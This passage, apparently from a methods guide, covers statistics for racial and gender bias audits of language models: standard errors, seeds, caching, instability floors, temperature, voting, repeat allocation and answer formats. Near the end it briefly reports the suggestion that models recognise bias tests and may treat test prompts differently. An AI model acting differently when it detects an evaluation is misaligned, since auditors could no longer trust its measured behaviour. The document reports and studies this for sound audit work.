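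The remedy is to average the answers within each case and then calculate the standard error from those averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for benchmark questions, and clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. On one reading test, in which many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The standard error in the example above was 62 percent too small, slightly outside that range.

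*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base sample-size calculations on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, not the raw number of responses.

The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same 2,000 calls by running every case five times under each kind of name. Differences in strength between cases then cancel out, and the standard error falls from 5.8 points to 1.3.

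### When every case is tried in every cell

In the fully crossed audit of 400 résumés, 40 pairs of answers differed and the gap was 6 points. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, that gap has a standard error of zero.

Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, explain that uncertainty about a fixed list of people comes from the outcomes that the experiment leaves unobserved. In a fully crossed audit, the model evaluates each person under every combination of the demographic attributes being tested. If the model is deterministic, this leaves no outcomes unobserved, so there is no uncertainty of this kind.

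The standard error of 1.6 points calculated earlier therefore applies only if the résumés are a random sample from a very large population. If they were instead a random sample of 400 from a district's 2,000 applicants, the audit would cover a fifth of the population, and the standard error would be 1.6 × √(1 − 0.2) = 1.4 points. If the audit covered all 2,000, the standard error would again be zero.

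When answers are random, there is again uncertainty about the listed cases, because the auditor knows the drawn answers but not the probabilities behind them. If the mean of p_ij(1 − p_ij) is 0.03 under each kind of name, the standard errors of the 6-point gap, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Design | Drawn answers | Decision probabilities, 400 résumés | Wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
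| Fixed answers, one call per cell | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Random answers, one draw per cell | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Random answers, two draws per cell | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

With one call per cell, the auditor cannot tell whether the first or the second row applies, because both can produce the same 40 discordant pairs. In either case, the figure of 1.6 is too large for the listed résumés, so using it is conservative.

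Repeats separate the two. When the auditor draws two answers to each prompt, half the share of repeated pairs that disagree is an unbiased estimate of the mean of p_ij(1 − p_ij). In this example 6 percent of the repeated pairs disagree, which gives 0.03. The auditor can then also estimate S²_effect, the quantity that Neyman had to leave out:

1. For each case, average the R draws in each cell and calculate the effect from those averages.
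2. Find the variance of these case-level effects. Here it is 0.0666.
3. Subtract the part due to the draws, which is (1 / 2^(2(K−1))) × sum over cells of m_cell / R. Here it is (0.03 + 0.03)/2 = 0.03.

The remainder, 0.0366, estimates the variance across résumés of the race effect on decision probabilities. Its square root is 0.19, so the effect varies greatly, with an average of −6 points and a standard deviation of 19 points. The variance would also be positive if names helped some applicants and hurt as many others, leaving an average gap of zero. The method needs repeated draws of the same case in every cell involved in the effect, because even ten draws under one name give no information about how that case would do under another.

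Setting the temperature to zero would also avoid random answers, but it changes the quantity under study. If the answer is a single token, the model then always gives the more likely answer. Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.52 under one name and 0.48 under the other. At temperature zero, the first name always gets a yes and the second always gets a no, so a difference of 4 points becomes 100. With chances of 0.9 and 0.6, both names always get a yes, and a difference of 30 points disappears. Miller advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce variance. In one of his examples, the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, and lowering the temperature to zero raises the average from 67 to 75 percent. The auditor should use the temperature at which the product runs.

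Miller's alternative is to read the probabilities directly, since some providers report the probability of each possible next token. If the model's first token is its decision, the auditor gets p_ij from one call without sampling noise. This does not work when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the decision then depends on which reasoning it produced.

### Draws that depend on each other

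The variance formula requires independent draws, and an auditor's software can break this condition without warning. Computers usually produce random draws with a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Some providers let users set the seed. If the seed, prompt, settings and model's scores are all the same, the answer will be the same too.

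The worst mistake is to use one seed for every case. Return to the example in which each case has a 0.6 chance of a yes under a white-associated name and 0.4 under a Black-associated one. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the software says yes whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the decision probability. If every call uses the same number, three things can happen:

- Below 0.4, every case gets a yes.
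- Between 0.4 and 0.6, every case with a white-associated name gets a yes and every other case gets a no.
- Above 0.6, every case gets a no.

The auditor thus finds no gap in 80 percent of runs and a gap of 100 points in the other 20 percent. The average gap across runs is still the correct 20 points. But all the answers within a group are identical in every run, so Neyman's formula always gives a standard error of zero, while the true standard error is 40 points. This is why Aronow and colleagues ask for a condition such as independence between units. Longer replies weaken the link between cases because the random numbers no longer line up with the same step of each reply, but the auditor cannot rely on this.

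Using the same random seed for every cell of a case, and a different seed for each case, can reduce the standard error. The two answers for a case then tend to agree unless the name shifts the probability enough to change the answer. In a fully crossed audit of the 200 cases with single-token answers, the standard error falls from 4.9 points to 2.8. The gain fades when the model writes a long reply, because the two replies can diverge after one different word.

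Caching can also make repeats useless. If the auditor's own software or the provider stores the reply to a prompt and returns it each time the prompt is repeated, ten repeats contain only one draw. Because the replies all match, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is deterministic. Some caches store only the model's processing of the prompt and still draw a new reply, so they don't cause this problem. An auditor can test for stored replies by repeating a prompt that should give varied replies, such as a request for a random number.

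### What the randomisation test now tests

Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, distinguish randomness in the potential outcomes from randomness that the experimenter introduces. A randomisation test holds the potential outcomes fixed and uses only randomness from the experimenter and, optionally, the analyst.

Taken literally, Fisher's hypothesis is then that the answer drawn for each case would have been the same under either name. This can be false even if the model ignores names completely, because two independent draws from the same prompt can differ.

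The test also works for a more useful hypothesis, that the name does not change any case's decision probability. If this is true, the model produces its answers in the same way whichever names the cases received, so the answers contain no information about the assignment. Given the answers, every possible assignment of names is as likely as the real one, so the auditor can shuffle the labels as before and get a valid p-value.

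This argument does not require independent draws, only that any dependence between them be unrelated to the names. In the example with one shared random number, if names made no difference, all the answers would be identical in every run and the test would never reject. An auditor who sends all the white-associated names in the morning and all the Black-associated names at night breaks this condition if the model behaves differently at night. Sending the calls in random order prevents this problem.

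When prompts are repeated, the auditor has to shuffle names between whole cases, keeping each case's answers together. Zhang and Zhao show why this matters using a trial in a Melbourne hospital. Six wards stopped their weekend allied health services, one ward per month, in random order, and the researchers measured how long patients stayed. For the simple difference in (logged) length of stay, shuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 and a 90 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.72. An ordinary regression on individual patients gave an interval from 0.24 to 0.34, about one-eighth as wide, even though only the order of the six wards was random. Adjusting for differences between wards made the intervals more similar in width, but the regression's was still less than half as wide.

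When a model's answers are fixed, a single discordant pair disproves the hypothesis of no effect, and McNemar's test is useful only for inference about a wider population. If the answers are random, though, such a pair can arise by chance, so McNemar's test becomes informative about the listed cases too. If changing the name leaves a case's probability of a "yes" at p_i, the pair "yes, then no" has probability p_i(1 − p_i), and so does "no, then yes". Discordant pairs should therefore split like tosses of a fair coin. The split of 32 to 8 among the 400 résumés, with its p-value of 0.0002, is strong evidence that names changed the decision probabilities of at least some of them. Full crossing has no random assignment to shuffle, so the test relies on randomness from the model's sampling, and the auditor has to be confident that the draws are independent. Zhang and Zhao call a test without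 physical randomisation a "quasi-randomization test", because its validity depends on such an assumption.

### A random variable or a fixed function

One could object that a language model's answer is never random, because computers generate random numbers with a deterministic procedure. On this view, the prompt and the seed together determine the answer, and the same prompt gives different answers only because the seed changes.

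Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for treating the answer as truly random. He considers the counterfactual question of what a model that gave a certain answer to one prompt might have answered to another. If the answer is random, the first reply gives no information about the second, so an auditor can learn what the model might have said by sending the other prompt, several times if necessary. Beckers proves that this follows from a causal model in which each token is a random variable.

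Chatzi and colleagues (2025) and Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) instead represent the model as a deterministic function with hidden random inputs, and keep those inputs the same when they change the prompt. Their method favours counterfactual answers close to the original one. Beckers objects that many such functions fit the same observed probabilities but can give very different counterfactuals, so choosing one introduces assumptions that the model's behaviour does not support. He accepts that favouring close answers is useful for some purposes.

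He also considers taking into account how the actual random number generator works. If the time of day sets the seed, then how the model would probably have answered a different prompt on Tuesday depends on whether we also imagine that it was Wednesday. He thinks such details are irrelevant to what people mean when they ask about a model's behaviour.

The dispute matters most for individual applicants. Suppose a model rejected an applicant with a Black-associated name, and the chance of acceptance was 0.4 under that name and 0.6 under a white-associated one. How likely would the applicant have been to be accepted under the other name?

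| How the two answers are related | Chance of a yes under the other name | Standard error around the drawn answers, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, as Beckers proposes | 60% | 4.9 points |
| Same hidden random number, which favours agreement | 33% | 6.3 points |
| Hidden inputs arranged to make the answers disagree | 100% | 0 |

All three rows fit the same decision probabilities, so an auditor who sees only the model's answers cannot distinguish between them without controlling the seed.

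Lu's correction is exactly right under the conditions in the last column. Each case there has its own random number and keeps it under either name, so in this example a Black-associated name never turns a no into a yes. The standard error around the drawn answers is then 6.3 points, the same as the corrected figure. An auditor who accepts the deterministic view and wants a result only for these cases and these seeds can therefore use the correction, but few auditors would want that, since the next run will use other seeds.

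The estimated average effect on decision probabilities is −20 points under both views, with a standard error of 6.9 points when each of the 200 cases gets one independent draw, so the auditor can report this result without choosing between them. The auditor can also estimate the two probabilities for a single applicant by repeating the prompts, but needs about 95 calls under each name for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6.

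## Measuring run-to-run variation and choosing the number of repeats

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes when the demographic signal changes. If a model's answers vary between runs, some decisions will flip even when the signal has no influence. The auditor can estimate how many by running each identical prompt again. The share of paired answers that differ is the instability floor.

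### The floor in a set of medical decisions

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the floor for six models making medical decisions. For each of sixteen invented patients, each model judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, read the results, decided whether to admit the patient, prescribed drugs and then wrote up the case. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions per patient. They ran the main model ten times on each patient, starting from the same description every time.

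Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers for each patient and decision, or 4,320 pairs across sixteen patients and six decisions. For the main model, which the software listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, the two answers differed in 374 pairs, a floor of 8.7 percent (95 percent interval, 5.6 to 11.7 percent).

| Decision | Floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 2.2% | 0–6.7% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 0–6.2% |
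| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0–16.7% |
| Treat as highly urgent | 7.6% | 0–17.1% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 5.1–24.2% |
| Advise caution about controlled substances | 17.9% | 6.4–29.6% |

The intervals are wide because there were only sixteen patients, and a few of them produced all the disagreement. In 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, all ten runs gave the same answer. The data show that the bottom row has a higher floor than the top one, but the order of the rows in between is uncertain. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution about controlled substances, so some of that decision's floor may come from the unclear question. Without that decision, the overall floor is 6.8 percent.

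The floors of the other five models ranged from 2.5 percent for Qwen3 4B to 23.7 percent for Phi-3 Mini. Those two are the smallest models in the set whose sizes are public, so size does not predict the floor here. The most variable decision also differed between models. Each model ran at its default settings, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor therefore can't assume that a floor measured for one model or decision applies to another.

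A small pilot by the same researchers shows why the floor matters. They ran four patients once under each of several descriptions. Changing the patient from a privately insured white man to a Black woman on Medicaid flipped 6 of 24 decisions, and repeating the original description word for word flipped 5. Without the repeat, the 6 flips would have looked like bias. The researchers later found that they had reworded one prompt for the original description, so neither count is reliable.

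### The flip rate and the size of the effect

Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how the flip rate depends on the floor. Take one case, with decision probability p under one signal and q under the other, and draw one independent answer under each. The answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the chance of a flip is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

The floor is 2p(1 − p) under the first signal and 2q(1 − q) under the second, and their average is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this average from the chance of a flip leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². Therefore

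expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)².

A flip rate close to the floor is no evidence that a model is fair, because a bias may raise the flip rate only slightly. Suppose changing the name raises the chance of a yes from 50 to 60 percent. Repeated runs with the same name would disagree 50 percent of the time for the first name and 48 percent for the second, so the average floor is 49 percent. The expected flip rate between names is this average plus the square of the effect (0.10² = 0.01), or 50 percent. An unbiased model with the same average floor would have a flip rate of 49 percent, so a 10-point effect on every applicant adds only one point. If all cases were like this one, an auditor who already knew the floor exactly would need about 19,600 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

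The comparison gets worse if the auditor measures the floor under only one signal. In this example, the floor under the first name is 50 percent, the same as the flip rate. If changing the name raises the chance of a yes from 0.6 to 0.8, the flip rate is 44 percent, which is below the first name's floor of 48 percent despite the 20-point effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running both conditions repeatedly, in random order, and reporting a separate floor for each decision.

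The formula also accounts for the results of the fully crossed audit of 400 résumés. The answers differed in 40 pairs, a flip rate of 10 percent, while two runs of the same prompt disagreed 6 percent of the time. The difference, 0.04, is the average squared effect. This fits the earlier estimate that the effects have a mean of −6 percentage points and a standard deviation of 19, since 0.06² + 0.19² is about 0.04.

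McNemar's test needs far fewer cases than a flip rate because it uses the direction of each change, which a flip rate ignores. Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.5 under one name and 0.6 under the other, with a single draw under each. Then 30 percent of pairs change from no to yes and 20 percent from yes to no, and about 390 cases give an 80 percent chance of detecting that imbalance.

Bellibatlu and colleagues evaluated McNemar's test in simulations based on their main model's answers. When they raised every decision probability by 10 points, the test detected the effect 44 percent of the time with 100 cases and 94 percent with 300. When they raised half the probabilities and lowered the other half, it detected an effect only 5 percent of the time with 300 cases, because the changes cancelled out. An auditor needs repeated draws under both signals to detect such opposing effects.

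### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but some variation can remain. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran five repeats at temperature zero. The floor fell to zero for three of the four models they ran on their own computer, and from 23.8 to 2.7 percent for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. Answers from gpt-oss-20b, which they tested through the hosting company Groq, still differed in 22 of 960 pairs (2.3 percent), compared with about 10 percent at a temperature of 1.

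The remaining variation on hosted models comes largely from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A hosting service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The scores for "yes" and "no" therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, and the answer can change if the two scores are almost tied.

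Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Longer replies leave more room for such splits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning, and 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers. Both figures are for a common 16-bit number format, and the variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers. A screening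 tool that reasons at length before deciding is therefore more likely to give varying decisions at temperature zero than one that answers with a single word.

Batch-invariant computation keeps the order of the additions the same whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but it is slower. In a separate speed test, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, have since cut the slowdown from about 62 percent to 34 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, both support the method, but that a single request needing identical answers can slow down every other request in its batch. This may be why operators mostly use the method for debugging.

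An auditor who runs an open model can turn on batch-invariant computation, while an auditor of a hosted model usually has to accept the provider's setup. Batch-invariant computation suits an audit only if the product uses it too, because otherwise the audit removes variation that real applicants face. Other things besides batch size may also change between calls. In the Groq test, 400 calls returned 48 different "system fingerprints", which are labels for the server's configuration.

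A few matching repeats do not show that an answer is fixed. If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering yes to a prompt, five repeats will all agree 59 percent of the time.

### Majority voting

An auditor could also reduce variation by drawing several answers to each prompt and keeping the most common one. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that taking the majority of five answers lowered their main model's floor from 8.7 to 5.3 percent, a relative reduction of 39 percent (interval 18 to 64 percent).

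Majority voting reduces disagreement between repeats much more when the model strongly favors one answer than when yes and no are almost equally likely. If the chance of a yes is 0.9, two single answers differ 18 percent of the time, while two majority votes of five answers each differ 2 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.6, the figures are 48 and 43 percent. About half of the main model's unstable decisions were close, with a share of yes answers between 0.3 and 0.7.

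Voting also changes the decision rule the auditor is testing. Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.6 under one name and 0.4 under another. The majority of five answers is yes 68 percent of the time for the first name and 32 percent for the second, so the gap grows from 20 points to 37. If the chances are 0.2 and 0.1, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. An auditor should therefore use voting only if the product does. If the product makes one decision per applicant, the auditor can average the repeated answers instead, which reduces the noise and leaves the expected gap unchanged.

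### Sharing random numbers between prompts

Unlike voting, reusing one random seed for all versions of a case can reduce noise without changing the decision rule. If Y₁ and Y₀ are a case's answers under two signals, the variance of their difference is

Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

Independent draws make the covariance zero. Shared random numbers usually make it positive.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, studied this method for comparing two models on the same questions. Their reasoning also applies to one model given two versions of a prompt. They proved that sharing random numbers always reduces the variance when there are two possible answers of one token each. The proof requires a sampler that would never switch away from a chosen token if that token became more likely, and the default sampler in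 the widely used PyTorch library meets this condition. For example, if the two prompts produce a given answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, independent answers differ half the time, while answers that share random numbers differ 10 percent of the time and always in the same direction. Sharing therefore reduces the noise variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.09.

In that simple setting, an auditor who can read the token probabilities directly does not need to sample. Coupling is more useful when the model writes some text before deciding, but the gain is harder to predict. In experiments on multiple-choice questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling cut the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent for very similar models but made almost no difference for very different ones. In an audit, coupling should help most when changing the signal leaves the rest of the reply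 nearly the same.

Shared seeds can also increase the noise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows in simulated economies that pairing reduces variance when outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated, has no effect when they are uncorrelated, and increases variance when they are negatively correlated. An auditor could cause a negative correlation by shuffling answer letters. If "A" means yes in one version of a prompt and no in the other, a random number that favours "A" pushes the two decisions in opposite directions. Each letter should therefore keep the same meaning in all versions of a case that share a seed.

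Different cases still need different seeds. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had small models answer sets of test questions between 30 and 100 times. In twelve runs where each answer had its own seed, he found no sign that answers to different questions tended to be right or wrong together. Answers did tend to be right or wrong together when all the questions in a pass shared a seed, partly because the same random numbers favoured the same answer letter across questions.

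Coupling also changes the meaning of a flip rate, so the formula for the expected flip rate, which assumes independent draws, no longer applies. With chances of 0.5 and 0.6, the coupled flip rate is 10 percent, far below the floor of 49 percent, even though the name changes the chance in every case. An auditor who compares them would wrongly conclude that the name has no effect. The floor is calculated from answers with different seeds, so any flip rate compared with it must be calculated that way too.

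Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, lets auditors set a seed, but not every provider does. Tonneau and colleagues report that OpenAI offers no seed setting for GPT-5.2. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, could set a seed for GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models hosted by DeepInfra, but not for Claude Haiku 4.5 through Google Vertex. Sharing a seed did not help in half of the 22 model configurations that accepted one, including every configuration with extended reasoning turned on. Rounding differences may be part of the reason, because a seed controls only the random draws (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). An auditor can check whether a seed works by sending the same prompt with the same seed several times.

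### More cases or more repeats

Suppose an auditor samples N cases from a large population and draws R independent answers to each case under each of two signals. The estimated gap then has variance

(S²_effect + W/R) / N.

S²_effect is again the variance of the signal's effect across cases. W is the noise from one draw under each signal, which is the average of p(1 − p) under the first signal plus its average under the second. More repeats shrink only the noise, while more cases shrink both parts.

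If the number of calls is the only limit, the auditor should therefore draw one answer per prompt and use as many cases as possible. In the résumé audit, S²_effect was 0.0366 and W was 0.06. With 4,000 calls, testing 2,000 résumés once under each name gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for testing 400 résumés five times under each name.

Repeats become worthwhile when cases are expensive, for example because someone has to remove demographic details from real files by hand. Let a be the cost of preparing a case and b the cost of one repeat, which is one call under each signal. The total cost is N(a + bR). For a given budget, the variance is smallest when

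R = √[(a/b) × (W/S²_effect)].

Suppose each résumé costs $2 to prepare and each call costs one cent, so a repeat costs two cents. The best number of repeats is then √(100 × 1.64), or about 13. The table shows what an auditor could do with $500.

| Repeats under each name | Résumés | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247 | 1.98 points |
| 5 | 238 | 1.43 points |
| 13 | 221 | 1.37 points |
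| 50 | 166 | 1.51 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats, so the auditor does not need to find the exact optimum.

The calculation is different for a fixed list of cases, such as when a school district wants to know how a model treats its 400 applicants. If the auditor tests all 400, only the noise term W/(RN) remains, and increasing the draws per prompt from one to four lowers the standard error from 1.2 points to 0.6. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the general formula for testing only part of a fixed list.

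New cases also have to be different enough from the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) found that testing a model on ten mathematics problems generated from each template, instead of five, lowered the standard deviation of its score by only about 2 percent. Likewise, an auditor who makes ten résumés from one template by changing the dates and employers gains much less than from ten separate résumés.

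Repeats tend to improve precision more in an audit than in an ordinary accuracy test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that the correlation between a model's repeated results on the same programming problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. At those values, even unlimited repeats would lower the standard error of the average score by only 3 to 23 percent, because most of the variation comes from some problems being harder than others. An audit that compares two versions of the same case cancels much of the variation between cases, so in the résumé example, unlimited repeats would lower the standard error of the gap by 38 percent.

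An auditor still needs some repeats to measure the floor, and can get them by drawing one answer for most cases and two or more for a random subset, under both signals. A pilot of this kind also supplies W and S²_effect for the formula, but it must not be too small. Bellibatlu and colleagues got a floor of 13.6 percent from an early run with four patients and 8.7 percent from sixteen. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* recommends pilots with at least 15 separate sources of problems.

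More cases are also better than more repeats for measuring the floor. For the controlled-substance decision, ten runs of 16 patients gave a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Two runs of 80 similar patients would have used the same 800 calls and given a standard error of about 4 points.

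## Checking whether answer format and wording drive the result

An audit's result can depend on whether the auditor asks the model for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of several candidates, and on how the auditor words the request. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models compared a man's résumé with a woman's. The models picked the woman's more often, even though men and women had matching qualifications, but came closer to parity when they judged each résumé on its own.

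### Ratings, decisions and rankings

A name can change a yes-or-no answer only in cases close to the boundary between yes and no. A rating from 1 to 5 has four boundaries, so a name can change the answer in more cases. Some of those changes have no practical effect. If an employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher, a candidate whose rating drops from 3 to 2 would not have been interviewed at either rating.

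A ranking can reveal a preference between two candidates who would both get a rating of 4, but it doesn't show whether the model would rate either of them as good enough. In a ranking, one candidate can move up only if another moves down.

Rankings are hard to interpret when the applications are identical except for the name. If the instructions require a strict order, the model cannot treat the candidates equally, so the order must come from the names, the positions in the prompt or chance. *Beyond the Name* (2026) compared forced choices with optional ties on 1,240 pairs of résumés per model. Seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of pairs when the instructions allowed it, but with forced choices the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. A comparison against Anglo candidates under forced choice gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look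 like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when the instructions allowed ties.

Showing each pair in both orders balances out the position effect, but a strong preference for the first position still reduces the measured effect of a name. Suppose a Black-associated name lowers a candidate's score by 0.5, and the model picks between two candidates using the formula for P(yes), with their two scores in place of "yes" and "no". Without a position preference, the candidate with the white-associated name wins 62 percent of the time, a gap of about 24 points between the two candidates. Now suppose the first position adds 2 to a candidate's score. The candidate with the white-associated name then wins 92 percent of the time when listed first and 18 percent when listed second. That candidate's average is 55 percent, so the gap shrinks to about 11 points.

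Allowing ties also has a drawback, because a model with a slight preference may declare a tie. The auditor then misses a preference that would decide the outcome in a product that doesn't allow ties. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats a refusal to choose as the correct answer for equally qualified candidates, but points out that many real systems require a choice. In those systems, an unbiased model should select each group about half the time. An auditor of such a system should therefore force a choice and show each pair in both orders.

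### A reversal in charitable aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether audit format could explain why audits of the same models disagree. The study had 14 models judge 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The requests came from 75 handwritten templates, each in eight versions in which the requester's name signalled one of four racial groups and one of two genders. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two to five requests, and divided $10,000 among the requests in each set.

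In the ratings, the models slightly favoured minority names over white ones, by 0.09 points for Black names (95 percent interval, 0.05 to 0.14), 0.06 for Hispanic names and 0.05 for Asian names. In the rankings, Asian names came 0.067 positions behind white names (0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic names came 0.044 positions behind, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black names showed no effect. So the direction clearly reversed only for Asian names. The models rated requests one at a time but ranked them in sets, so the reversal could come from the task or from seeing the competing requests.

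How models divided the money depended heavily on how obvious the comparison was. In transparent sets, the same appeal appeared several times under different names, and the median model split the money equally every time. In disguised sets, both the names and the appeals differed, and Lukk rotated the appeals so that each racial group appeared equally often with each appeal and in each position. The median model split the money equally in only 2 percent of the disguised sets that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

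Lukk concludes that audits with identical applications understate bias. But part of the increase in measured bias when applications differ may be noise. He averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, which counts chance differences in either direction as gaps, and these differences are small when a model splits everything equally. Comparing two sets of names from the same racial group would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

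His ranking instructions did not allow ties, but some models gave them anyway, in 6.8 percent of transparent sets that varied race and in 0.06 percent of disguised ones. Counting these invalid answers as ties changed the racial estimates by at most 0.002 positions.

### The same test in hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They paired each of 12 invented profiles per domain with all 40 names Lukk had used. Five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Including additional checks, the study used 40,726 requests.

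The ranking sets were of four kinds, with 150 of each in every domain.

| Names | One profile, repeated four times | Four profiles of different quality |
|---|---|---|
| From four racial groups | Transparent audit | Disguised audit |
| All from one group | Only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | Placebo |

The placebo sets provide the check on chance that the aid study lacked, because any gap they show between arbitrary groups of names is a false positive.

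The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and of female names with male ones, across three domains and three formats. None remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The main test, which they fixed before collecting data, was whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring reversed between ratings and rankings. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

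| Hiring format | Black names minus white names | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking (positive means a better position) | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |

Some comparisons would have been significant if tested alone. Black names had a rating advantage of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, and both intervals exclude zero. The p-value for the lending result is about 0.002, but the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, requires the smallest of 36 p-values to be below 0.05/36 = 0.0014 unless several others are also small. Both advantages are in the same direction as the one Lukk found and about half the size, so a small rating advantage remains plausible.

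The decision format was unlikely to reveal a gap. Each racial group received 600 hiring decisions across the five models, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points is about one decision. Names evidently changed very few answers, which would be expected if few of the 12 profiles were borderline.

### What the null result excludes

Vohra and Ravikiran also used equivalence tests, which can show that an effect is smaller than a chosen margin. The test succeeds when the entire 90 percent interval lies between the negative and positive values of the margin. Their margins were two of Lukk's published effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions.

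The ratings ruled out an effect of 0.090 points in all three domains, though in hiring the interval reached 0.084, just inside the margin. For the hiring rankings, the interval first reached 0.174 positions, far outside the margin. The researchers then collected 3,000 more rankings, which they disclosed they had decided to do after seeing the first result, and the combined interval reached only 0.052. The lending and triage rankings could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty of the size Lukk reported could exist there.

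The exclusion for hiring rankings also concerns Black names, whereas the clear ranking penalty in Lukk's study was for Asian names. The new study allowed ties, so it cannot show whether forcing the models to rank contributed to the original reversal. The researchers reran Lukk's aid requests on their five models and got effects in the same directions as his, but the intervals included zero.

To check that their analysis could find a gap, they added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings.

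| Disparity added | Disparity found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis found the two larger added disparities but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero. The effects in dispute are below 0.1, so the equivalence tests are better evidence about them than this check. Adding a disparity also tests only the analysis, not whether the models associated the names with the intended groups, which the study did not measure.

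### Position and recognition of the audit

In the disguised rankings, the first application in the prompt gained an average of 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the study does not establish that position matters more than names. Rotating the names through the four positions kept the position effect from favouring any group.

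The models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the names signalled four racial groups or only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. They never tied the sets with different profiles. Lukk had suggested that models split money equally between racial groups because they recognise a bias test, or because such prompts resemble bias tests in their training data. He also considered a simpler explanation, that equal treatment is correct when applicants have equal needs. The ties between applicants with different hobbies fit this explanation.

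They do not settle the matter, because the models also described the hobby comparisons as bias tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier prompts in a new session and asked what the request was for, once with a list of possible purposes and once as an open question.

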